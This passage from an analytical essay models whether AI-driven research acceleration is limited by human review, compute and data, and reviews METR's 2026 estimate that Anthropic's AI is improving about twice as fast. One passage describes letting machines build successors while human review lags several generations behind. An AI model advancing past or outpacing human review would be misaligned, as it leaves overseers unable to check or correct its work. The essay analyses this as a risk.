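If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would overtake every exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can show whether capability would become infinite, because that depends on how the process behaves at all later levels. Estimates of the returns to research are therefore better evidence about the next few doublings than about where the process ends.

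### Why a formula's infinity is not a prediction

In the earliest of these models, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), a society spends a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists, who make computing cheaper, so that the same sum buys more of them. If the first year's money buys a tenth as much capacity as all human computer scientists have, the equations give the artificial scientists infinite capacity after about 11 years. With a tenth of that money, this takes a little over 21 years.

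Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. In his own equations, he assumed that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He noted that this had so far depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor, and that people's faith in undiscovered ones rested only on past performance. He thought infinity was too high an estimate, but that a hundredfold increase in the scientific community was very likely within those 11 years.

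The equation must therefore stop being accurate by the date at which it reaches infinity, but that date is very little help in predicting how far growth gets before then. In Yudkowsky's four-year series, five of the first ten doublings happen in the last seven weeks, so a slight difference in when the process fails determines whether the gain is large or enormous. To predict the outcome, a researcher has to know what the equation leaves out, such as the physical limits of chips or the shortest possible training run.

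Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average number of tasks a machine completes before it makes a mistake. A machine that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake in 100 tasks, and one that is right 99.9% of the time makes one in 1,000. Improving from 99.9% to 100% makes the average infinite, although the change in reliability is small. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure, is the length of task an AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test, but the machine might still be worse than people at other kinds of thinking.

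## What one slow step does to a fast process

If some of the work has to wait for a person, the contributions of people and machines no longer simply add up, as they do in Moravec's equation. The usual way to calculate the cost of such a wait is Amdahl's law, which goes back to an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about computers with many processors:

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

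Here p is the share of the original time spent on work you can speed up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. The speedup is the old total time divided by the new one. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for programming and testing and 10 for decisions that only people can make. Machines that program and test 100 times faster finish their part in 0.9 days. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it is about nine times as fast.

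| Share of the work that machines speed up | Machines 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

The last column equals 1/(1 − p). With 90% of the work sped up, the gain never exceeds 10 times, and with 99% it never exceeds 100 times. Once machines are fast, reducing the human share of the work helps much more than speeding up the machines further. If people do 10% of the work, increasing the machines' speedup from 100 times to 1,000 times raises the overall speedup only from 9.2 to 9.9. Keeping the machines at 100 times and cutting the human share to 1% raises it from 9.2 to 50. If writing code was a third of software work, as Narayanan estimated, instant coding makes a project at most one and a half times as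 fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project keeps the same tasks in the same order, but in practice people change what they do. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get a more powerful computer often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. A laboratory where programming takes almost no time might run a hundred tests before each human decision where it used to run one, which might improve the decision.

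Amdahl's law also describes a single speedup, not a process that repeatedly speeds itself up. A ceiling of 100 times would still let a laboratory do a century's research in a year. We have to model the slow step as part of a feedback loop to find out whether progress keeps accelerating.

### Three months of review in every round

Suppose machines need two years for the first doubling of capability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose also that people spend three months reviewing each new version before the machines may start on the next.

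| Doubling | Machine time | Human review | Time for this doubling | Total time | Human share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 3 months | 27 months | 2.25 years | 11% |
| 2nd | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 3.5 years | 20% |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 4.25 years | 33% |
| 4th | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 4.75 years | 50% |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 3 months | 4.5 months | 5.1 years | 67% |
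| 10th | about 34 hours | 3 months | just over 3 months | 6.5 years | 98% |

The review delays the tenth doubling from just under four years to about six and a half, and capability is now finite at every date. After that, the doubling time stays near three months, so capability grows about sixteenfold every year. Twenty doublings, roughly a millionfold increase, take nine years, compared with forty at the original pace of one doubling every two years.

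The human step slows growth from hyperbolic to fast exponential. Defenders of the human speed limit are right that people end up setting the pace, since human review takes up 98% of the tenth round. But that pace could still be much faster than the one people manage alone.

A one-week review of each doubling would delay the tenth by only ten weeks and allow 52 doublings a year afterwards. A one-year review would delay the tenth doubling until the fourteenth year and limit growth to one doubling a year.

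The limit becomes much tighter if each version is harder to check than the last. If the review starts at three months and takes 25% longer every round, progress is fastest around the fifth doubling, which takes about nine months. The tenth doubling takes 22 months, and later ones take longer. This is the strongest case for a human speed limit, but it needs evidence that checking gets harder that quickly.

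### Complements and substitutes

The review example assumes that nothing can replace the reviewers. Economists would call their work and the machines' work complements, because more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other, just as extra left shoes don't help someone who has no right ones. Substitutes, such as gas and electricity for heating a house, can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. It is above 1 for substitutes, below 1 for complements and zero for perfect complements such as left and right shoes.

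Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this distinction to research. In their model, research consists of many tasks, and machines do a share a of them while people do the rest. If the elasticity between tasks is one half, research output R follows from

1/R = a²/M + (1 − a)²/L

where M is the amount of machine work and L the amount of human work. Let L be 1, so that people without machines produce an output of 1. If machines do 90% of the tasks and M grows without limit, the first term vanishes and R approaches 1/0.1², or 100. If they do half of the tasks, the ceiling is only 4. With perfect complements the ceiling at 90% would be 10, exactly as in Amdahl's law. Output can rise at all because people who used to cover every task can now concentrate on the few that are left.

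When research tasks are complements, automating a fixed share of them raises the level of technology but typically leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, because researchers are still scarce. Growth can be permanently faster if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Progress is then exponential even with a fixed number of researchers, because they work on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over every task, technology can reach infinity at a finite date, as long as new ideas do not become too hard to find.

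At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula can reach infinity even if people keep some of the tasks. Charles Jones later marked a step in the published proof as wrong, but the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct one. Above 1, ordinary investment in machines would cause an explosion even without new automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to treat it as the natural case that tasks are complements, with an elasticity below 1.

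They call this a "weak link" process because its weakest link limits the whole chain. Their example is computing, which has become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly over that time because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency. Much of what people buy has little to do with calculation, so the example is convincing for the economy. It is less convincing for AI research because calculation is a much larger part of that work.

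Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines in the United States have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to faster-improving machines. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, finds that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

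The result depends heavily on the elasticity. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated, but it assumes an elasticity of 1, which rules out bottlenecks. It accepts that bottlenecks would slow growth, but adds that automating further tasks fast enough could make up for them.

### Whether the human share shrinks

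Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort will stay proportional to the size of the task, however good the machines become. The model treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that an AI agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also check the agent's work, correct it and divide the task into pieces. Total human effort H is

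H = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) × E

where the three c's are the effort per decision that goes into checking, correcting and dividing. A better agent makes the sum in brackets smaller, but a task twice as large still needs twice the human effort. This changes only when every term in the brackets is zero, and then the agent can do the whole task by itself.

In a simulation where 30% of decisions were novel, people working with an ordinary agent spent 0.84 units of effort per decision. With a much better agent, which caught most of its own mistakes, they spent 0.36. Specifying the novel decisions took 0.30 of that, and the better agent did not reduce this part.

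If 90% of scientific work is routine, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to ten times. Liang says this matches a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. But it matches only the ten-year figure. Finishing in five years would take a speedup of 20 times, which requires at least 95% of the work to be routine.

In one of Liang's examples of teamwork, agents that make each person ten times as productive reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18. The project still takes more than half as long as before, because the people have to fit one another's work together and they now produce much more of it.

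The model assumes that decisions are roughly independent, that each is either novel or routine, that people must inspect the output, that people know what they want, and that the agent doesn't learn during the task. Liang admits that the main result is "essentially bookkeeping", because these assumptions already make each kind of effort proportional to the task's size. If the agent did learn, so that the chance of a novel decision fell to a half at the second decision, a third at the third and so on, a person would have to specify only about 14 decisions in a million, compared with 300,000 if the chance stayed at 30%. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because of such learning, but wrote in March 2026 that no existing system learned this way.

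Liang claims that new ideas in AI research come one after another, since each builds on the last, and that running more copies of a machine can't change this. Even if the model is right, human thinking speed sets the pace only while humans have the ideas. A machine that had the ideas itself and thought 100 times faster than a person could do in under four days what would take a person a year, though serial thinking would still be the bottleneck.

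*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the opposite assumption, that the human share keeps shrinking as AI improves. It uses a version of the task model with a fixed number of researchers and computers. Better technology lets AI do more kinds of task, which the paper calls capability, and more work per unit of computing power on each task, which it calls efficiency. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if both improve fast enough:

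λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

λ and β mean the same as in Jones's equation for ideas, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. If efficiency lags behind capability, a fixed stock of computers must cover more and more tasks. If capability lags behind efficiency, the tasks that only people can do slow the whole process.

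In this model, growth can go to infinity even though the human-only share never reaches zero, as long as that share shrinks fast enough. With perfect complements, reducing the share from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling on research from 10 times to 100 times, and reducing it to 0.1% raises the ceiling to 1,000 times. In the review example, the share doesn't shrink, so the ceiling stays the same.

To estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking, the paper uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. It assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. It calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. It attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

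The paper expresses both conditions as returns, which must be above 1. Capability returns are 3.45, while efficiency returns are only just above 1. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the paper repeats the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the published ranges.

| Result | Share of the 200,000 calculations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so growth becomes hyperbolic | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
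| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

According to the paper, the 49% depends on how the ranges were chosen, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the calculations. If so, the main bottleneck is how much research a computer can do, rather than people.

The capability estimate deserves some doubt, though, because it comes from 96 tasks, mostly in software, and treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. Deciding whether to release an AI system may take a person only an hour, but a company or government may want a person to decide even when AI could. A longer time horizon would not remove that step. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

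### Computing power for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how a shortage of something other than people can weaken the feedback loop. It calculates the loop's overall strength by multiplying the strengths of its links. Suppose that algorithms 1% better make a model 0.8% more capable, and that a model 1% more capable finds further improvements 0.5% faster. One trip round the loop then turns a 1% improvement into a 0.4% improvement. If a shortage of computing power cuts the second link from 0.5 to 0.1, that 0.4% falls to 0.08%.

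Progress can keep accelerating without growth in staff or hardware only if this figure and the direct effect of existing algorithms on finding new ones add up to more than 1%. In a 2026 research note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Computing power may be the most serious candidate for the slow step. Researchers often have to train a model to learn whether an idea works, and a million AI researchers sharing one data center might spend most of their time waiting to use it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu try to measure how far researchers can make up for a lack of computing power by thinking harder. They collected data on wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic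 and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.58% more computing power per employee. At that elasticity, computing power and employees are strong substitutes, so whether an explosion occurs would depend on the ordinary returns to research.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a specification that counts experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements, so extra AI researchers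 would add nothing if the number of large experiments stayed fixed.

The two results disagree because one uses computing power as the input, which got cheaper, while the other uses experiments, which got more expensive. The data can't show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and the amount of computing power used for research is a guess. It is always set at a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As Whitfill and Wu point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing costs differently, which would make the two inputs weak complements.

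Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to the objection about computing power by calculating how fast software could improve with unlimited AI researchers and no new computers. That speed changes enormously as the elasticity approaches 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
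| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

Estimates of the elasticity for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI has used 0.7, a figure from American manufacturing, which gives a maximum of about six times. Tom Davidson, who wrote the reply, thinks a maximum below ten is implausible for AI research, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early and improve every part of the software. He also points out that economists measured these elasticities where the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten.

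Davidson adds that if better algorithms make software twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. A critic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, which still need just as much computing power. But such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power. Davidson sees no sign that this slowed the improvement of algorithms.

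This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but total computing power was growing too. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger models. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites work that attributes a gain of almost 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023 mostly to such improvements. Without them, the gain would have been about 2.6 times. Progress might therefore be much slower if computing power stopped growing. Davidson himself sees only a 10 to 40% chance of a very fast software explosion, which he defines as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training computation in under a year, with no new hardware.

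### Training data

AI systems learn from examples that somebody has to produce. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, said that much of what AI researchers know exists only in their heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, he expects that collecting enough recordings would take months and that the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects such delays to stretch a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, said that the number of top experts available to hire is limited.

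Forethought replied in 2026 that one way software improves is by learning the same thing from less data. Teenagers show that this is possible by learning to drive in about 20 hours. A learning method can also work far beyond the field it was invented for. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, produced expert play in both games.

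The reply concedes that data would slow an explosion in two ways. Today's models learn from the work of human experts, and once AI is better than those experts, it will have to create better examples itself. AI also understands current techniques partly because people have written millions of pages about them. No such pages will exist for a technique that AI invents, so it may understand that technique less well.

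But Forethought expects these problems to make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise need four months to get from human level to somewhat beyond it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If shortages of data make each step take 50% longer, the times become six months and one and a half months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

Whether that is right depends on the kind of delay. If collecting data adds a fixed two months to every step instead of 50%, the same steps take six months and three months, and no later step can take less than two. Reed's recordings would cause this kind of fixed delay, at least until AI could learn from much less data. Forethought's argument that AI might stop needing the recordings is therefore stronger than its argument that the delays would be proportional.

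Forethought would be surprised if a lack of data made a software explosion take more than twice as long. But it accepts that a lack of data might considerably delay when AI can do AI research without people, because examples of good research judgment are much scarcer than examples of code.

### Changing the process

The main reply to all these limits is that the slow share of the work can change, because people organize research around whatever is scarce. As Forethought notes, economists usually find that labor and equipment replace each other more easily over long periods than over short ones. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies need time to invent methods that suit the new mix of the two. If AI systems doing research could reorganize a laboratory in days instead of years, a bottleneck that looked permanent might last only a few weeks.

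In the review example, a small but steady improvement is enough to remove the limit. Suppose the review takes three months in the first round and 20% less in each later one, perhaps because automatic tests replace more of the reading. Infinitely many reviews would then take 15 months in total. With the machines' four years added, the formula again reaches infinity, this time at 5.25 years. An improvement of 10% per round would put the date at 6.5 years.

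Review time cannot keep shrinking if a person still has to read something and make a decision. But even a one-day minimum would allow a doubling every day if nothing else slowed the process, so the human speed limit would exist but make little practical difference.

Some slow steps are hard to redesign because no faster check finds the same faults. People usually automate the easiest steps first, so the remaining ones may be hard to remove. A smaller experiment saves time only if its result holds for the full-sized model.

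People could instead keep the full three-month review and let the machines start on the next version during the review. If one team reviews the versions in order, it approves the tenth doubling after five and a half years instead of six and a half. But the machines would finish that doubling just before the end of the fourth year, when the team was still reviewing the fourth version. People would be checking machines that had already designed several generations of successors, and if they found a fault in the fourth version, they might have to discard all the work that followed.

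## What measurements inside AI companies show

If people set the pace of AI research, the records of a company that uses AI to do this research should show progress following the number of researchers and how fast they work. Better tools might raise the pace once, but going much faster would require hiring more people. If machines are escaping the human limit, progress should grow faster than the number of researchers, and the gap should widen with each new model.

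Outsiders rarely see AI companies' internal records. The best evidence so far comes from METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic and from figures Anthropic has published.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

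Salvaggio describes the report as "commissioned by Anthropic" and notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public. But METR says it took no payment, only free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. The table gives METR's estimates, as Bot Mutiny reports them.

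| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Central estimate from AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across different ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making almost two years of progress in one. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later gains look too large, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. A company that starts behind can also improve faster than the field as a whole for a while as it catches up.

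The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a steady pace with one jump, at the model Mythos Preview. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump less likely. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have been unusually large, in which case the jump might be temporary. But METR, which saw Anthropic's training records, is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

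METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The caution is sensible, because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the whole field began to improve about 90% faster in April 2024, when Anthropic's engineers were each still writing about as much code as in 2021.

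METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this conclusion or the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra notes that the missing passages include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speedup, and Mowshowitz notes that they include its analysis of bottlenecks. METR says much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The public therefore has fairly good reason to believe that Anthropic has sped up, but has to trust METR about the cause.

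Anthropic's own estimates are similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. A fuller version that METR read in private gave a central estimate slightly under two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

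### How much faster the researchers must be

Researchers contribute only part of AI progress, so a doubling in the speed of progress does not mean that they work twice as fast. The usual measure of their speedup is serial labor acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an acceleration of four as the point where a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without getting tired. The speedup has to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as programming.

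Cotra calculates how much faster software must be improving if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress. A model's capability depends on the amount of computation used to train it multiplied by how efficiently the software uses that computation, so the growth rates of the two factors add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computation still contributes one, software must contribute three to bring the total to four, three times as much as before. If software used to contribute two thirds of the progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

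Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power are about equally important, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments keeps growing on its previous trend, making software improve twice as fast takes four times as much labor, and three times as fast takes nine times as much.

The last step in the calculation allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speedup from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary speedup is about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

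The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. The table shows the same calculation for several overall rates, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. The calculation assumes that software used to account for between half and two thirds of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress, compared with before | Software progress needed | Serial labor acceleration needed |
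|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 to 2.8 times | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.8 times | 3.7 to 4.6 times | 14 to 21 |

The figure of 1.4, which covers models from all developers, would require researchers to be only about three times as fast. The top of the confidence interval would require them to be 14 to 21 times as fast, which is hard to believe at a company where people still make most of the important decisions.

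Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about a twelvefold gain from the internal models. Such reports are weak evidence. In an experiment in early 2025, METR had software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Today's agents are far better, and Anthropic's staff have much more practice with them, so AI is very unlikely to be slowing the staff down. Their estimates could still be far from accurate.

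Surveys have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence of low risk, and objected to its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a broader survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) found that they typically thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People finish more tasks with AI, but many of the extra tasks were not important enough to do before.

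### More computing power for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the company would not leave its experiments on their old path. If AI makes researchers more productive, each can test more ideas, so it pays to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

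Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also provides K times as much computing power. Software progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, with AI accounting for 55% of the speedup and computing power for 45%. With this split, METR's estimate implies that AI accounts for 44% of Anthropic's acceleration, computing power for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

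METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. But that doesn't rule out growth in computing power for experiments, which a company can increase by moving chips away from training.

Tadepalli's argument also changes Cotra's result. If labor and computing power grew together, researchers would only need to be two to three times as fast to make software improve two to three times as fast. The same measured progress is therefore consistent with a serial labor acceleration of about twofold or about ninefold, depending on how many chips Anthropic gave its researchers.

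The argument assumes that computing power costs about the same per unit however much a company wants. If chips are scarce, the company has to take them from training or from paying customers, and each extra unit costs more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives Tadepalli's own calculation that AI would deserve 80% of the credit only if this cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. It also quotes some of METR's interviews, in which one researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another credited AI with letting them run many more experiments at once. These remarks suggest that researchers ran more experiments, but Anthropic would have to publish how it divided its chips to settle the matter.

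What counts as an acceleration caused by AI is also open to question. If Anthropic bought more computing power for research because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused that purchase too. Tadepalli's division between AI and chips helps predict what would happen if chips ran short, but it does little to test the claim that people set the pace, since neither factor is human.

### Why counting code is misleading

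Other figures from Anthropic look much more dramatic. The amount of code each engineer added was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 when Anthropic began letting Claude run code instead of only suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, each engineer was adding eight times as much per day as before. According to an October securities filing reported by Infobae, Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September, and the amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

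Claude has also become better at some research tasks. In one test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. These are all Anthropic's own figures, and no outsider has audited them.

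Anthropic itself wrote that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the gain might be. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is then the square root of the increase in code:

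√8 ≈ 2.8

This assumes that coding and other work can replace each other moderately well, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. In Kwa's results, other values hardly change the answer.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | How much faster people code per hour | Share of time they now spend coding | Total output of a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
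| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

If coding can't replace other work, people spend less time on it, so only an enormous speedup could have produced eight times as much code. That speedup frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. If coding can replace other work, people spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out when code output has increased about eightfold.

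They don't cancel out for much larger increases. If you put the newer figure of 45 into the same equations, a researcher's output rises by a factor of anywhere from 3.7, at an elasticity of 0.5, to 12, at an elasticity of 2. The amount of code rose from eight times the old level in the second quarter to 45 times in the third, and it's hard to believe that research output rose nearly as fast. The amount of code was at best a rough guide to research output, and by the autumn it probably wasn't a useful guide at all.

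Kwa gives several reasons why even 2.8 may be too high. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same task. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code were equally verbose, output per researcher would be only about twice the old level. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include charting how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. Some people may also write more code because it has become fun.

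But AI probably helps with other work too. If it made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything except coding, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. In July, Kwa's best guess for the gain from coding agents alone was about 2.5, though the gain may have grown by the time METR finished its study. Kwa's guess still fits Tadepalli's account of the acceleration more easily than it fits Cotra's tenfold guess.

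### Who leads the research

Anthropic measures research automation more directly. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and none of it reached the highest level of autonomy on the company's scale. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a change in how they rate work could affect the trend.

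Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But many curves can fit six months of data, and the easiest work is usually automated first. Narayanan objects that people would remain a bottleneck in the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and this objection applies however long the trend continues.

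Even if Narayanan is right, a rise from under 1% to 26% matters, because leading a piece of research includes some of the decisions that people used to make while directing agents, and each of those decisions had to wait for a person. Anthropic has not reported how long the remaining decisions take. A manager who spends ten minutes a day on a project that Claude leads is much less of a bottleneck than one who spends the whole day on it.

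### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Anthropic's staff and computing power are still growing, so an acceleration today does not show that progress would keep accelerating without such growth. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that progress would keep accelerating without it if AI research became at least 15% more productive each time models improved by one point on Epoch AI's capability index. They found that the gain had been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point makes research four times as productive, while a 9% gain makes it 2.4 times as productive.

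By this estimate, the loop needs to be about 1.7 times as strong for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and say the gain has been rising, so they don't rule out reaching that point in the near future.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates a much larger gap. He presents a chart based on the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving extremely fast compared with other technologies, but thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. If so, AI could do more of the research every year without speeding up progress.

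Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published less than six weeks later, weakens this part of his case with data from unreleased models that he could not have seen. It weakens his main argument less, because a company can double its pace with more chips and only a weak feedback loop. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that researchers need better data. The large difference between his estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues is a reason not to rely on either.

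Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, takes a similar position in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He expected AI assistants to bring at least a year of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. METR's results fit that forecast and the early stage of an explosion equally well. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But we can't tell from one year of faster progress whether the next will be faster still.

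### How much people still slow research down

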